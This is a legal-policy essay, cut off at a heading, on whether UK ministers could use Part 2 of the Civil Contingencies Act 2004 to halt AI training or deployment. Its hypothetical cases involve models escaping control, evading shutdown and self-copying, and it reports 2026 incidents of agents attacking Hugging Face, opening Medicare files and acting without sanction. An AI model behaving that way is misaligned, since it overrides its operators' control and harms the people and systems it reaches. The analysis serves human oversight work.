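# Using Part 2 of the UK Civil Contingencies Act to halt AI

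## What Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act is

Whether British ministers could lawfully stop an AI system tomorrow, without a new Act of Parliament, depends mostly on Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Part 2 (sections 19 to 31) is the UK's general emergency powers law. It lets the King, acting on ministers' advice, make temporary law by Order in Council, a legal instrument that needs no prior vote in Parliament. If arranging an Order in Council would cause serious delay, a senior minister (the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or the Commissioners of the Treasury) can make the law instead. These temporary laws are called emergency regulations, and they can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including banning an activity, requisitioning or destroying property, setting aside an existing statute and making disobedience a crime.

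Part 2 does not mention artificial intelligence or computers. No government has ever used it, so there is no practice to copy and no court has ruled on emergency regulations made under it. A lawyer advising a minister would have to work from the text, the official Explanatory Notes and what ministers told Parliament in 2003 and 2004. The text is unlikely to change soon. Any amendment would take an Act of Parliament, and when the Cabinet Office consulted on the whole Act between July and October 2026, it particularly wanted views on local resilience, the role of mayors, and whether central government's own arrangements should come under the Act. *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), the Cabinet Office's paper, still describes Part 2 as a last resort for the most serious emergencies.

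### Origins

The Act followed protesters' blockades of fuel depots in the autumn of 2000, severe floods soon after, and an outbreak of foot and mouth disease among livestock in 2001. *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a short guide by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit then in charge of emergency planning, gives all three as the background to the government's review. But Baroness Scotland of Asthal, the Home Office minister who introduced the Bill in the House of Lords, traced the review to a promise made in November 2000 after the floods (Hansard, 2004). Foot and mouth can therefore only have strengthened a case that ministers had already accepted. She also denied that the Bill was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and said it was about generic capacity and not justified by any single risk. That helps anyone who wants to apply the power to AI, since ministers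 designed it for dangers they could not list.

The Civil Contingencies Act replaced two older statutes. The Civil Defence Act 1948 had organised local preparations for a Soviet attack. The Emergency Powers Act 1920, the ancestor of Part 2, was passed soon after the First World War, when wartime emergency law had lapsed and ministers remembered a recent police strike. Under the 1920 Act, the monarch could proclaim a state of emergency if interference with food, water, fuel, light or transport was on a scale that would deprive the community of the essentials of life. The government could then rule by regulation. An AI attack on the power grid might have met that test, but an attack on the telephone network or hospital computers would have fitted it badly. The Secretariat listed the loss of communications systems among the new risks that the old Act did not properly address.

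Governments used the 1920 Act twelve times in 84 years, last in 1974, always to keep supplies moving during industrial action. An order to halt an AI system would have nearly the opposite aim, so these precedents give little help on what it should contain. The years after 1974 may be more instructive, because Parliament passed much emergency legislation for particular sectors and, as the Secretariat acknowledged, ministers then had less reason to use the general power.

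### Part 1 and Part 2

Part 1 of the Act covers local planning and divides public bodies and utilities into two categories. Category 1 responders, such as the police, fire services, councils and NHS bodies, have to assess risks, keep emergency plans and warn the public. Category 2 responders, such as electricity distributors, train operators and telephone companies, have lighter duties to co-operate and share information. According to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004), a minister can order a Category 1 responder to act in an emergency, but only by performing a function it already has. Part 1 gives ministers no way to order a private AI company to stop anything, so they would need to use Part 2.

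The two Parts also set different thresholds. Part 1 requires only that an event threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment in "a place" in the United Kingdom. For Part 2, the damage must threaten the whole United Kingdom, England, Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland or one of the nine English regions. When MPs examined the Bill in committee, one speaker gave a failed electricity substation as an example of an event that local bodies should plan for but that would never justify national emergency regulations. The same speaker, in the debate reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2004), pointed out that the only substantive difference between the definitions was the size of the area, and that the required seriousness was the same. So a fault that cripples one hospital's computers is a Part 1 matter however bad it is for that hospital, but the same fault in every hospital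 in the North West could fall under Part 2.

### What the Joint Committee changed

Douglas Alexander, the Cabinet Office minister, published a draft of the Bill on 19 June 2003. According to Hansard (2003), he promised Parliament more flexible and more proportionate tools for the most serious emergencies. A Joint Committee of MPs and peers, chaired by the MP Lewis Moonie, then examined the draft and reported on 28 November in *Draft Civil Contingencies Bill* (2003). The committee warned that in the wrong hands the Bill's power could "undermine or even remove legislation underpinning the British constitution", a passage quoted by the civil liberties group Statewatch in *UK: The Civil Contingencies Bill* (2003). The government published its reply and the revised Bill on 7 January 2004, as Hansard (2004) records, having accepted 38 of the committee's 50 recommendations.

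The government narrowed the draft Bill's definition of an emergency by removing threats to the political, administrative or economic stability of the country. Had those words stayed, ministers could have argued that an AI system which corrupted an election or wrecked an industry was an emergency on that ground alone. Statewatch thought the concession made little difference. In its second analysis, *UK: Civil Contingencies Bill*, it noted that the activities of banks and the performance of public functions had reappeared later in the Bill, as things that emergency regulations might protect. Section 22 of the Act still lists them, but only as purposes that regulations can serve once an emergency exists, and the Explanatory Notes state that disruption of these activities is not necessarily an emergency in itself. The change therefore made the powers harder to invoke, although Statewatch was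 right about how far the regulations could go.

The second change probably matters more to an AI company. Under the draft, emergency regulations would have counted as an Act of Parliament for the purposes of the Human Rights Act 1998. British courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, but they cannot quash it. The government dropped the clause, and under section 30 emergency regulations now count as subordinate legislation, the kind of law that ministers make under an Act and that a court can strike down. A company ordered to shut down a model could therefore ask a court to strike down the regulations behind the order.

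The committee also wanted a list of twenty-two constitutional statutes, from Magna Carta onwards, that no emergency regulations could touch, but the government refused. Its legislative drafters had advised that courts would never read the power as extending that far. The final Act expressly protects only Part 2 itself and the Human Rights Act. In the interests of open government, the committee also asked ministers to publish draft emergency regulations in advance. They refused, but if they had agreed, there might now be a model text to adapt.

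Ministers also abolished the royal proclamation of a state of emergency, for their own reasons. Baroness Scotland called the new process simpler and said that the Palace had agreed to it. Statewatch objected that a proclamation had been a way to tell the public, as well as Parliament, that something exceptional was happening. Now the person making emergency regulations must begin them with a statement that specifies the emergency and declares that the legal tests are met. The January Bill would also have let a minister declare by order that a given event counted as an emergency. The Act as passed keeps that power in Part 1 but not in Part 2. Under Part 2, ministers can add to the list of services whose disruption counts as a threat to human welfare, if both Houses approve a draft first, but they cannot declare by order that a particular AI training run is an emergency.

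Opinion on the result stayed divided. Moonie said the changes were better than he had feared. In November 2004, days before the Bill became law, an opposition speaker in the Lords still complained that the definition of an emergency was too wide and that a future government might abuse it (Hansard, 2004). The Lords Constitution Committee later recommended the scrutiny of the draft Bill as a model for future emergency legislation, in a passage reprinted in the *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee's report on COVID-19*.

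### The tests and the triple lock

A minister who wanted to stop an AI system under Part 2 would have to meet several tests, roughly in this order. There must be an emergency, which section 19 defines as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment across a wide enough area, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. There must be an urgent need for new law to prevent, control or mitigate an aspect or effect of the emergency. Each provision must be appropriate to that purpose, and the regulations cannot, among other things, impose conscription, ban strikes or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. They must name the Parts or regions in which they apply, which leaves open what they could achieve against computers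 abroad. Their effect must be in due proportion to the aspect or effect of the emergency that they address, and they must be compatible with Convention rights, the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights that British courts enforce. The regulations lapse after thirty days, or sooner if both Houses of Parliament do not approve them within seven days of receiving them, though ministers can make new ones.

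Officials and ministers summarise much of this as the "triple lock", a phrase that does not appear in the Act. The three locks are emergency, necessity and proportionality. They are easily confused with the three conditions in section 21, which are emergency, necessity and urgency. In the triple lock, urgency is part of necessity, and proportionality comes from sections 20 and 23.

Under the Secretariat's guide, the third lock requires regulations to be proportionate to whichever part or consequence of the emergency they target. Baroness Scotland described it to the Lords in nearly the same way, using the words "in due proportion" that are now in the Act. Some official summaries call it "geographical proportionality", which suggests that the regulations need only cover no more of the country than necessary. That label probably comes from the link between two rules in section 23, one on naming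 the area and one on due proportion. The Explanatory Notes combine them: regulations can apply in a region only if applying them there is in due proportion to the emergency. Area is therefore one of several things to weigh. If ministers closed every data centre in the South East to stop one model, and the danger were confined to that region, the order would pass a purely geographical test but could easily fail the one Parliament enacted.

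The second lock also differs between sources. Both the guide and the minister's speech require that existing powers are insufficient and that there is no time to pass a Bill in the usual way. Section 21 is looser. It is enough, for example, that existing legislation "might be insufficiently effective", and the section does not mention a Bill. A court would apply the section, though it might look at the speech if it found the words unclear.

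### Models, training and data centres

The AI models at issue here are very large files of numbers. Software combines those numbers with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets the numbers. A program runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

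Deployment means making a trained model available for use, either to the public or only to the staff of the company that built it. Companies increasingly deploy models as agents, which can run code, send messages and operate other computers over many steps without a person approving each one.

AI models are trained and deployed at scale in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with the power supply and cooling to run them. Data centres often house machines for many unrelated customers, so cutting the electricity to stop one model could also take a hospital's records or a bank's website offline.

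A halt, meaning a legally binding stop, is simpler to order for training than for deployment. A large training run is usually in a known place under one company's control. A halt would stop the run, though the company could normally resume it later from saved copies of the unfinished model. Shutting down a data centre stops only the copies of a deployed model running there, and anyone with the model file and enough hardware can start it again elsewhere.

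### Three working cases

In the live attack, AI agents running in a UK data centre are already disrupting hospitals and the electricity supply. Someone subject to British law can switch the machines off, so this seems to be the case where Part 2 is most likely to be useful.

The training run is a harder case. Testers warn that a model being trained in the United Kingdom may escape control, meaning that its developer might no longer be able to correct it or shut it down. No harm has occurred, and ministers have only a technical judgement, which the company and other experts may well dispute. But if the testers are right, stopping the run now would achieve the most, because nobody has yet copied or released the finished model.

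The foreign-hosted model runs in data centres in the United States, and attackers are using it against systems in the United Kingdom. The damage in Britain could be as bad as in the live attack, and section 19 expressly covers events outside the UK. But the people who could turn the computers off are also in the United States.

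## Whether a danger from AI counts as an emergency

Ministers can use Part 2 before an AI system has hurt anyone, but the system must threaten a kind of damage that section 19 covers. That section's definition of an emergency has three parts, covering human welfare, the environment and national security. Under section 21(2), the emergency must also have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur.

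The live attack passes both tests fairly easily. The training run is a much harder case, mostly because of awkward drafting. Section 19 defines an emergency as something that threatens damage, and section 21 applies a timing test to the threat rather than the damage.

### The three limbs

A situation threatens human welfare only if it involves, causes or may cause at least one of eight harms: death; illness or injury; homelessness; damage to property; or disruption to supplies (of money, food, water, energy or fuel), to communications, to transport or to health services. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* describe this list as exhaustive. Fiona Mactaggart, the Home Office minister who defended the clause in the Commons committee, said a closed list let Parliament know in advance what could qualify. She told MPs in the afternoon debate (TheyWorkForYou) that the list therefore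 had to be as inclusive as possible. She added that the damage to human welfare must also be serious.

The environmental limb also has a closed list: contamination of land, water or air with biological, chemical or radioactive matter, and disruption or destruction of plant or animal life. It would be relevant if, say, AI agents took over the controls of a chemical works and emptied its tanks into a river. A disease that someone designed with an AI model's help would usually fall under human welfare anyway.

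The security limb covers only war, which includes armed conflict, and terrorism. An earlier version of the Bill might have left room for other threats, but ministers closed the list in autumn 2004. Hansard's *HL Deb 09 November 2004 vol 666 cc755-816* (2004) records Lord Bassam of Brighton explaining the change to peers. The Act uses the definition of terrorism in the Terrorism Act 2000, which requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. An AI agent that cuts off a hospital's power because its training went wrong has no such cause, although a group that sent it might. Hacking by a foreign state is also outside the limb if it falls short of armed conflict. For most AI dangers, a minister would therefore have to rely on the human welfare limb.

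None of this depends on what causes the damage. Ministers removed the word "flooding" from the definition because, as Lord Bassam accepted, a serious flood would qualify through its effects. A danger from AI can qualify in the same way, even though the Act does not mention AI. Under section 19(6), the danger can also start abroad, so a model in Virginia can create a British emergency if it threatens damage to the United Kingdom or to one of its Parts or regions.

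### How bad is "serious"?

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "serious", so the best guide is the examples Mactaggart gave when MPs pressed her. In the morning debate, recorded on TheyWorkForYou, she said that floods like those of 1953, which by her figures killed 307 people and made 30,000 homeless, could be an emergency. Of the recent episodes, she thought the 2000 fuel blockades were the most likely to have triggered the powers, more because of the danger to health services and human welfare than because of the fuel shortage itself.

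Sobig, a computer virus that spread in August 2003, is the closest example to an AI incident in the debates. Elfyn Llwyd, a Welsh MP, cited a press estimate that it had done as much as $14.62 billion of economic damage worldwide. He complained that the Bill's wording on communication systems would cover such a virus even though it had never put anyone at risk. Mactaggart replied that Sobig did not meet the test, because the disruption had to be a serious threat to human welfare.

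If she was right, an AI attack that costs businesses billions is not an emergency unless people also lose something they need to live safely. The opposition still wanted to delete communications from the list, arguing that any dangerous failure would also disrupt transport, health or some other listed service. The committee rejected this by ten votes to seven. Mactaggart maintained that a complete collapse of telecommunications might be a national emergency on its own. That reading would help ministers if AI agents brought down the telephone and internet networks and no one could yet show that patients were suffering.

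### AI harms that the list leaves out

Mass unemployment is not on the list, and the omission looks deliberate, since the government took economic stability out of the draft definition, as Hansard records. But the listed harm can be indirect. Llwyd reminded the committee of an example from the Joint Committee on the draft Bill, in which a collapse of the money supply would injure nobody directly but could lead to riots and a widespread loss of services. A minister could argue in the same way that AI-driven job losses may cause homelessness or illness. A court would probably be unpersuaded, because accepting this argument would bring back most of what the government agreed to remove, and because job losses that build up over months leave time for an ordinary Bill.

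The theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is also outside the list. A thief who copies the file leaves the original intact, so the theft itself damages nothing and stops no service. It counts only if what the thief might do next could cause a harm on the list. For example, the situation may cause disruption of energy supplies if there is good evidence that a hostile group has stolen a model able to attack the electricity grid and plans to use it. A theft about which nothing more is known is a serious crime and perhaps an intelligence disaster, but it is not an emergency.

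Loss of control has the same gap. Suppose a model copies itself to a server that its developer cannot reach and then does nothing. Many AI researchers would regard that as one of the most alarming events imaginable, but escape is not a listed harm. Ministers would also have to connect the escape to deaths or failing services, so testers who want a warning to be legally useful should explain that connection. For example, a warning that a model may evade shutdown is much more useful to a minister if it adds that the model has shown that it can disable hospital networks.

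It is less clear whether an AI agent that scrambles a company's records without harming the machines has done "damage to property". The Act does not define property. When MPs asked why the phrase was there, Mactaggart gave the example of damage to a nuclear power station, which is plainly physical. Richard Allan, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, wanted to delete the phrase because he thought anything could be damage to property. The criminal law of England and Wales supports a narrow reading. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 covers only tangible property, and it does not treat a change to a computer's contents as damage unless the change impairs the machine's physical condition. A court need not apply that rule to a statute with a different purpose, but a minister would be unwise to rely on corrupted data alone. The question hardly matters in the worst cases, because scrambled patient records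 disrupt health services and scrambled bank ledgers disrupt the supply of money, and the Civil Contingencies Act covers both kinds of disruption.

### Adding to the list

Section 19(4) lets ministers add services to the list or remove them. The Explanatory Notes say the power to add is needed because a service may become so essential that losing it would warrant emergency powers. Cloud computing, which organisations rent from distant data centres, is an obvious candidate for addition. But ministers can add only the disruption of something, so they could not use the power to add "loss of control of an AI system".

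The power is also slow, since both Houses must approve a draft. Mactaggart conceded that ministers could not use it while Parliament was not sitting, and said it was meant more for updating the definition than for use in a crisis. The power may also be weaker because section 19(4) covers only an event that "involves or causes" disruption, whereas the eight existing harms count if an event "may cause" them. A newly added service might therefore be protected only once the disruption had begun.

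If ministers added data centres to the list, an order closing every data centre that runs AI would itself cause a listed harm. That would not make the order unlawful, but it would give opponents a good argument that it was disproportionate.

### Can a training run be an emergency before any harm?

Here the definition and the timing rule collide. The argument that ministers could act early goes like this:

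1. An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage, so the damage need not have happened.
2. A situation can threaten human welfare if it "may cause" a listed harm, such as loss of life.
3. A training run is a situation, and this run may cause loss of life, because the model may escape control and attack hospitals or the power supply.
4. The run is therefore an emergency already. As it is under way, the emergency "is occurring", and section 21(2) is satisfied.

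On this early reading, a minister does not have to show that the escape is about to happen, because the dangerous situation already exists. On the rival, late reading, an emergency begins only when the damaging event begins or is about to begin. The run would then be at most a possible cause of a future emergency.

The text strongly supports the early reading. Section 31 applies the section 19 definition throughout Part 2, so "emergency" in section 21 ought also to mean a threatening situation. Regulations may be for the purpose of "preventing" an effect of the emergency. An effect that ministers can still prevent has not happened yet, so an emergency must be able to exist before its effects do. In ordinary speech, too, people call it an emergency when a river is rising fast above a town, before the water reaches the first house.

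The second step is the weakest. Under section 19(2), a situation threatens damage "only if" it may cause a listed harm. This makes a possible harm necessary for a threat, but not sufficient. The word "threatens" must therefore require something more, which the Act does not specify.

The words "about to occur" are also a problem. If a situation becomes an emergency as soon as it threatens harm, an emergency that is about to occur is a threat that is about to arise, which is a strange thing to legislate for. The phrase would still have meaning, for example if a developer had announced that a dangerous run would start on Monday. The late reading fits the wording even less well, because it makes "threatens" almost redundant.

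Ministers presented Part 2 as a last resort, and courts tend to read powers to override ordinary law narrowly. Every large dam and nuclear power station may cause loss of life, and so may the slow spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. If each of these is an emergency that "is occurring", the country is in a permanent emergency and the first lock does not limit the use of Part 2. A supporter of the late reading could add that Part 1 of the Act lets ministers give orders for "preventing the occurrence of an emergency", while Part 2 has no such words, so Parliament evidently chose to legislate for prevention only in local planning.

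In 2004 Mactaggart answered the worry about permanent emergencies, though she was not discussing AI. She said that the definition dealt with the type of event, and the need for action dealt with its degree. A dam in good repair would not justify emergency regulations, even if it met the definition in section 19, because there is no urgent need for new law. The opposition read the definition just as broadly, but objected to its breadth. Allan compared it to a cheap lock that anyone could open with a credit card, and he had not changed his mind by the end of the day.

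The Explanatory Notes do little to settle the matter. Their examples are a terrorist attack, disruption of fuel supplies, chemical contamination and an epidemic. These are all names for events already under way, which suggests that officials had such events in mind. But the Notes offer them as examples of events that could satisfy the definition, and the commentary on section 21 only repeats the timing rule.

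Ministers were less consistent about whether a threat must be imminent. Allan proposed inserting "immediate" throughout the definition. Mactaggart resisted, saying that the idea was already implied and that without an immediate threat it was "very difficult to imagine" how the tests could be met. That remark could be used to oppose early action, but she found the immediacy in the conditions of necessity and urgency (now in section 21), not in the definition. She then gave an example that supports early action. A biological agent that caused birth defects might call for urgent action at once, even though it would do no visible harm for nine months. Oliver Heald, for the Conservatives, had made the same point about BSE, the cattle disease that can infect people who eat contaminated beef. The illness might take years to appear, but people would have to stop eating the meat immediately.

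These examples are less like the training run than they first seem. With BSE and the birth defects, people are already being exposed to the danger, and only the symptoms come later. A model still in training has not reached anyone. Nigel Evans, another Conservative, offered a better comparison when he described an asteroid due to strike the Earth in five years. Nothing has happened yet, but waiting would be foolish. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and nobody can calculate how an unfinished model will behave.

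The millennium bug may be the closest match, and it supports the late reading. Many experts had feared that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000. Mactaggart described it as an "apparently impending potential emergency" that turned out not to be one. If a situation that may cause harm is already an emergency, the bug was an emergency in 1999 whether or not anything failed in January 2000. Her phrase suggests that she saw it as a possible emergency that never became one. She raised it to defend a power to settle such cases by order. The final Act left that power out of Part 2, so a disputed warning about an AI model now has to meet the definition of an emergency without it.

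On balance, the early reading is better, since it fits the defined term and the ministers' speeches support both readings. But "threatens" must mean more than "could conceivably lead to". There should be an identifiable model, a plausible route from that model to a listed harm, and evidence for each step. A general belief that advanced AI is dangerous would not be enough, even if correct.

Ministers could declare in their opening statement that an emergency is occurring and, in case a court disagrees, that one is about to occur. The fallback works only if testers expect the escape soon. If they expect serious harm a year after training ends, ministers would have to rely on the claim that an emergency is already occurring, and would also struggle to explain why Parliament could not pass a Bill in the meantime.

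### What probability amounts to a threat?

Suppose testers estimate a 2 per cent chance that a training run will produce a model that escapes and disrupts hospitals and electricity across England, killing 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 200 (0.02 × 10,000), the same as for a storm surge with an 80 per cent chance of killing 250 people on the east coast. Almost everyone would say that the surge threatens loss of life, but many would hesitate to say the same of the training run.

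The Act sets no probability threshold. A disaster need not be more likely than not, since a dam with a one in three chance of bursting above a city plainly threatens the city. The drafting history also supports counting unlikely disasters as emergencies. Llwyd pointed out that the draft Bill had covered an event that "presents a serious threat", whereas the revised Bill covered one that "threatens serious damage". He worried that the event no longer had to be serious. A 2 per cent risk may well threaten serious damage, even though it is not obviously a serious threat.

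A court might borrow a test from child protection law. In *Re H* [1996], the House of Lords held that harm is "likely" if there is a real possibility of it that nobody could sensibly ignore, given how grave the harm would be. On that approach, the graver the harm, the lower the probability required. A 2 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths would probably qualify, while a one-in-a-million chance of the same harm probably would not.

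The 2 per cent figure is harder to establish. Engineers can estimate the chance of a storm surge from past surges, but no comparable record exists for models escaping control, so the figure is a judgement. If the company's own experts put the chance at 0.01 per cent, the expected deaths fall from 200 to one. That disagreement is far larger than any plausible one about what "threatens" means. A minister has to be satisfied that there is an emergency, and a court would mainly ask whether that view was reasonable, so the quality of the testers' evidence is likely to matter more than the exact figure.

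### Three incidents from 2026

AI agents have already done things in the real world that their makers did not intend. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI says the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July it concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

The kind of harm, rather than the location of the computers, would almost certainly have prevented this from being a British emergency. A break-in at one technology company is not a listed harm to people in the United Kingdom, and even Sobig, which disrupted the internet far more widely, fell short in the minister's view. Ministers would have had a better argument about what might come next. Patrick Mercer, a Conservative MP, had asked the committee about a small bomb in Birmingham and intelligence that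 the bombers planned more. The first explosion might not be serious enough by itself, but the wider situation might be. In the week before OpenAI identified its agents, a minister could have reasoned similarly about Hugging Face, but would have needed evidence that the next target was something like a hospital network or the grid. That argument would have been hard to make once the company had contained the agents.

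In another incident, an AI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Doing the same to NHS records would be a grave breach of privacy, but it would not count as an emergency, because privacy is not on the Act's list and reading a file does not disrupt a health service. It could count if hospitals across a region had to take their systems offline to find out what the agent had done, because the event would then have disrupted health services, even though the hospitals had switched off the systems themselves.

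The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has also reported that AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. An unsanctioned action is not a listed harm either, and most such actions could be harmless. The report is more useful as evidence that agents can go beyond their instructions outside a laboratory, and it comes from the testers a minister would be most likely to cite. It could therefore support one step of the case against a dangerous training run. The minister would still need a reason to think that the model being trained would go on to cause deaths or cut off essential services.

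On these facts, none of the three incidents would have met the definition. That should worry anyone who hopes to use Part 2 in response to early warning signs, because the signs so far have been break-ins and disobedience, while the definition lists harms such as deaths and lost services.

### The three working cases

The live attack is an emergency. AI agents are disrupting hospitals and the electricity supply, both kinds of disruption that the Act lists as harms, and deaths may follow. Ministers would only have to show that the damage is serious and threatens at least a whole region. They would not need to prove who sent the agents or why, because they would not need to rely on the part of the definition that covers terrorism.

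The training run is probably an emergency if the testers can describe how this model might cause a listed harm on a large scale, with test results to support this, but probably not if they can say only that it "may escape control". Even the stronger case depends on the early reading, which no court has considered, so a minister who acted would be taking a real legal risk.

Whether an attack using the foreign-hosted model counts as an emergency depends on its target. If attackers are using the model to disable British hospitals, power stations or telephone networks, an emergency is occurring under section 19, even though the computers running it are in the United States. Section 19 is unlikely to cover the theft of company secrets or personal data, however much is taken.

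## Whether new powers are needed when others exist

Ministers can use Part 2 only if new law is necessary to deal with the emergency and the need for it is urgent. Section 21 lets them turn to Part 2 whenever another law might not work well enough, and Parliament designed none of the older powers for stopping AI. This weakens the argument that a company ordered to stop its AI system will probably make, that ministers should have used a power they already had. The urgency requirement is a more serious obstacle, at least for the training run.

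### Necessity under section 21

Section 21(3), as enacted, requires that it be "necessary to make provision" for preventing, controlling or mitigating an aspect or effect of the emergency. "Provision" here means legal rules. If a data centre operator will switch off its machines when a minister telephones and asks, a new rule is unnecessary, although the operator might want one as protection against customers suing for breach of contract.

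Courts usually treat "necessary" as a moderately demanding requirement. In a 1988 case about an insider dealing inquiry, Lord Griffiths placed its meaning somewhere between "indispensable" and "useful", and offered "really needed" as the nearest paraphrase. The Civil Contingencies Act makes the requirement easier to meet where another law provides similar powers.

Subsection (5) deals with emergency regulations that repeat an existing law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, already makes it a crime to cause serious damage to human welfare through unauthorised acts on a computer. Repeating that offence would do little against AI agents, which no court can convict. Subsection (6) matters more here, because it deals with regulations that do something ministers could have done under a different Act. Such a regulation counts as necessary if, in particular:

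- using the other Act would risk serious delay;
- ministers cannot find out whether the other Act allows the measure without risking serious delay; or
- the measure "might be insufficiently effective" under the other Act.

Any one of these three grounds is enough, and ministers need only show a risk of delay or that the other law might work badly. Suppose government lawyers are 80 per cent confident that an older statute lets a regulator disconnect a data centre, but could settle the remaining doubt only by going to court while hospitals were failing. Ministers could then use Part 2 instead. The words "in particular" also mean the three grounds are only examples, so a minister could offer another reason. This favours the government in an AI emergency, because it is often unclear how old statutes apply to new technology.

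The grounds only overcome the objection that another law exists, and the regulation must still help with the emergency. An order to close a data centre that the agents left yesterday would not be necessary, however poor the alternatives. Whether a delay is "serious" also depends on how fast the danger is developing. An hour's delay may be serious when hospitals are losing power, but if a training run has six months left, waiting a fortnight to stop it may not be.

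It is also unclear whether subsection (6) covers many of the other powers. These work by directions to a single company, and a direction may not be "provision which could be made under an enactment". If it is not, ministers would have to satisfy the ordinary meaning of "necessary" in subsection (3). They would need to show that a direction would be inadequate, which is harder than showing that it might be.

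### Urgency and the one-day Act

Section 21(4) requires the need for the provision to be urgent. It does not define urgency, and it has no wording like "might" or "risk" that would make the test easier for ministers to meet.

The obvious alternative to emergency regulations is an ordinary Bill, which Parliament can pass very quickly. It passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, Saturday 12 April 2025, so that ministers could keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. That Act dealt with an emergency at one company, so it would weaken a minister's claim that there is no time to legislate about one AI company.

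The need for a rule can probably be urgent under section 21 even if Parliament could pass a Bill before any harm occurs. The section does not mention Bills, and a rule that has to exist by Thursday is urgently needed whether ministers or Parliament will make it. A company could argue otherwise, and a court might still give some weight to Parliament's ability to act in time when deciding whether the rule was "necessary", especially if Parliament was sitting and the party leaders had offered to help.

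Section 21(4) also does not depend on why the need became urgent. Ministers who had known for years that they had no power to stop a dangerous model could still act when one appeared, because their delay would not make the need less urgent.

### What ministers could do under existing law

The table sets out five powers in force in 2026 and one in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ofcom is the communications regulator.

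| Power | What it could stop | Whom it binds | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act 2003, section 132 | All or part of a network or communications service, and so a data centre's connections | Communications providers, on Ofcom's direction | Hours, in principle |
| Online Safety Act 2023, sections 144 to 147 | British users' access to a service, or its payments and advertising | Internet providers, app stores, payment companies and similar businesses | Days or weeks, because Ofcom must go to court |
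| Energy Act 1976 | The supply or use of electricity and fuel | Energy suppliers and businesses that use energy | Perhaps a day, if ministers obtain an Order in Council |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A takeover, or the transfer of an asset such as a model | The parties to the deal | An interim order can come quickly, but a full review takes at least weeks |
| NIS Regulations 2018 | Poor security at an essential service | Operators of essential services and some digital service providers | Usually weeks |
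| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Part 4 | A threat to national security from a compromised system | Regulators and the bodies they regulate, including larger data centres | Quickly, once in force |

The Communications Act makes it hardest for ministers to show that they need new powers. Under section 132, a Secretary of State who reasonably believes it necessary for public safety, public health or national security can require Ofcom to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network. The company can object only afterwards. AI agents that attack hospitals over the internet need a connection, so disconnecting the data centre would stop the attack even though the machines kept running.

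It is less clear whether section 132 could be used against the data centre itself. The Communications Act covers "associated facilities", which broadly means facilities that support a network or the services provided over it. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a building full of AI chips qualifies. Section 21(6) lets ministers avoid this kind of doubt by using Part 2. But the doubt hardly matters if the network operator is willing to disconnect the building.

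The Energy Act is promising despite its age. Its ordinary powers are for conserving energy, which would be a false reason for stopping an AI system. But it also has reserve powers, which an Order in Council can activate when there is an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies. The live attack might meet that condition. Ministers could then restrict the data centre's use of mains electricity and of diesel for its backup generators. However, the reserve powers exist to control the sources and availability of energy, so a court might object if the government's real aim was to protect hospital computers.

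The Online Safety Act is poorly suited to halting AI. Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a service only if the provider has broken its duties under the Act or, for an interim order, has probably broken them. The Act regulates only some AI chatbots. An order also only limits British users' access to a service, so it would not stop a model abroad from launching attacks on Britain. The National Security and Investment Act applies when someone gains control of a company or an asset. Ministers might use it to block the sale of a dangerous model to a hostile buyer, but it does not apply to a company training its own model, because training is not an acquisition.

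The NIS (Network and Information Systems) Regulations require operators of essential services to manage cyber risks and report incidents. They cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as some digital service providers. Twelve regulators enforce them and can order companies to fix security failings. In a speech republished by the parliamentary monitoring site Westminster Brief, the minister who opened the Lords second reading of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill acknowledged that the government had "no emergency power within the NIS regulations", even if the intelligence agencies learned of an incident that threatened national security.

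None of these powers could stop a training run at a British data centre unless they were misused. The company is not selling the model or offering it to the public, and its cyber security may be good. Ministers can therefore show most easily that existing law is inadequate in the case of a training run, although that case fits the definition of an emergency less well.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

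The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill part of the gap. According to the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* page, ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025 to reform and add to the NIS Regulations. It would bring larger data centres under the Regulations for the first time, along with companies that manage other organisations' computers. Regulators could also designate important suppliers as "critical suppliers" and regulate them.

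Part 4 would let a Secretary of State give directions to regulators and regulated bodies when national security is threatened. In the Lords, the minister said a direction might require a whole sector to follow new guidance in a crisis, or one organisation to take technical steps to remove an intruder from its network. The minister described these directions as a last resort, for use only where strictly necessary for national security.

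A direction to isolate machines that are attacking hospitals would be much like removing an intruder. The agents might instead, however, belong to a paying customer whose contract allows them to be in the data centre. It is unclear from the minister's examples whether Part 4 could be used to shut down a customer's program or a whole building. But Part 4's trigger looks wider than the war and terrorism limb of section 19, so ministers might be able to direct a data centre under it without knowing who sent the agents.

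It is also uncertain whether a direction could bind an AI developer. The Earl of Effingham, replying for the Conservatives, complained that AI did not appear to feature in the Bill. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment by Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones that would add AI products to the definition of a relevant digital service. They tabled it to find out if the definition already covered AI models, which suggests that experienced peers could not tell from the text.

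### The October clause

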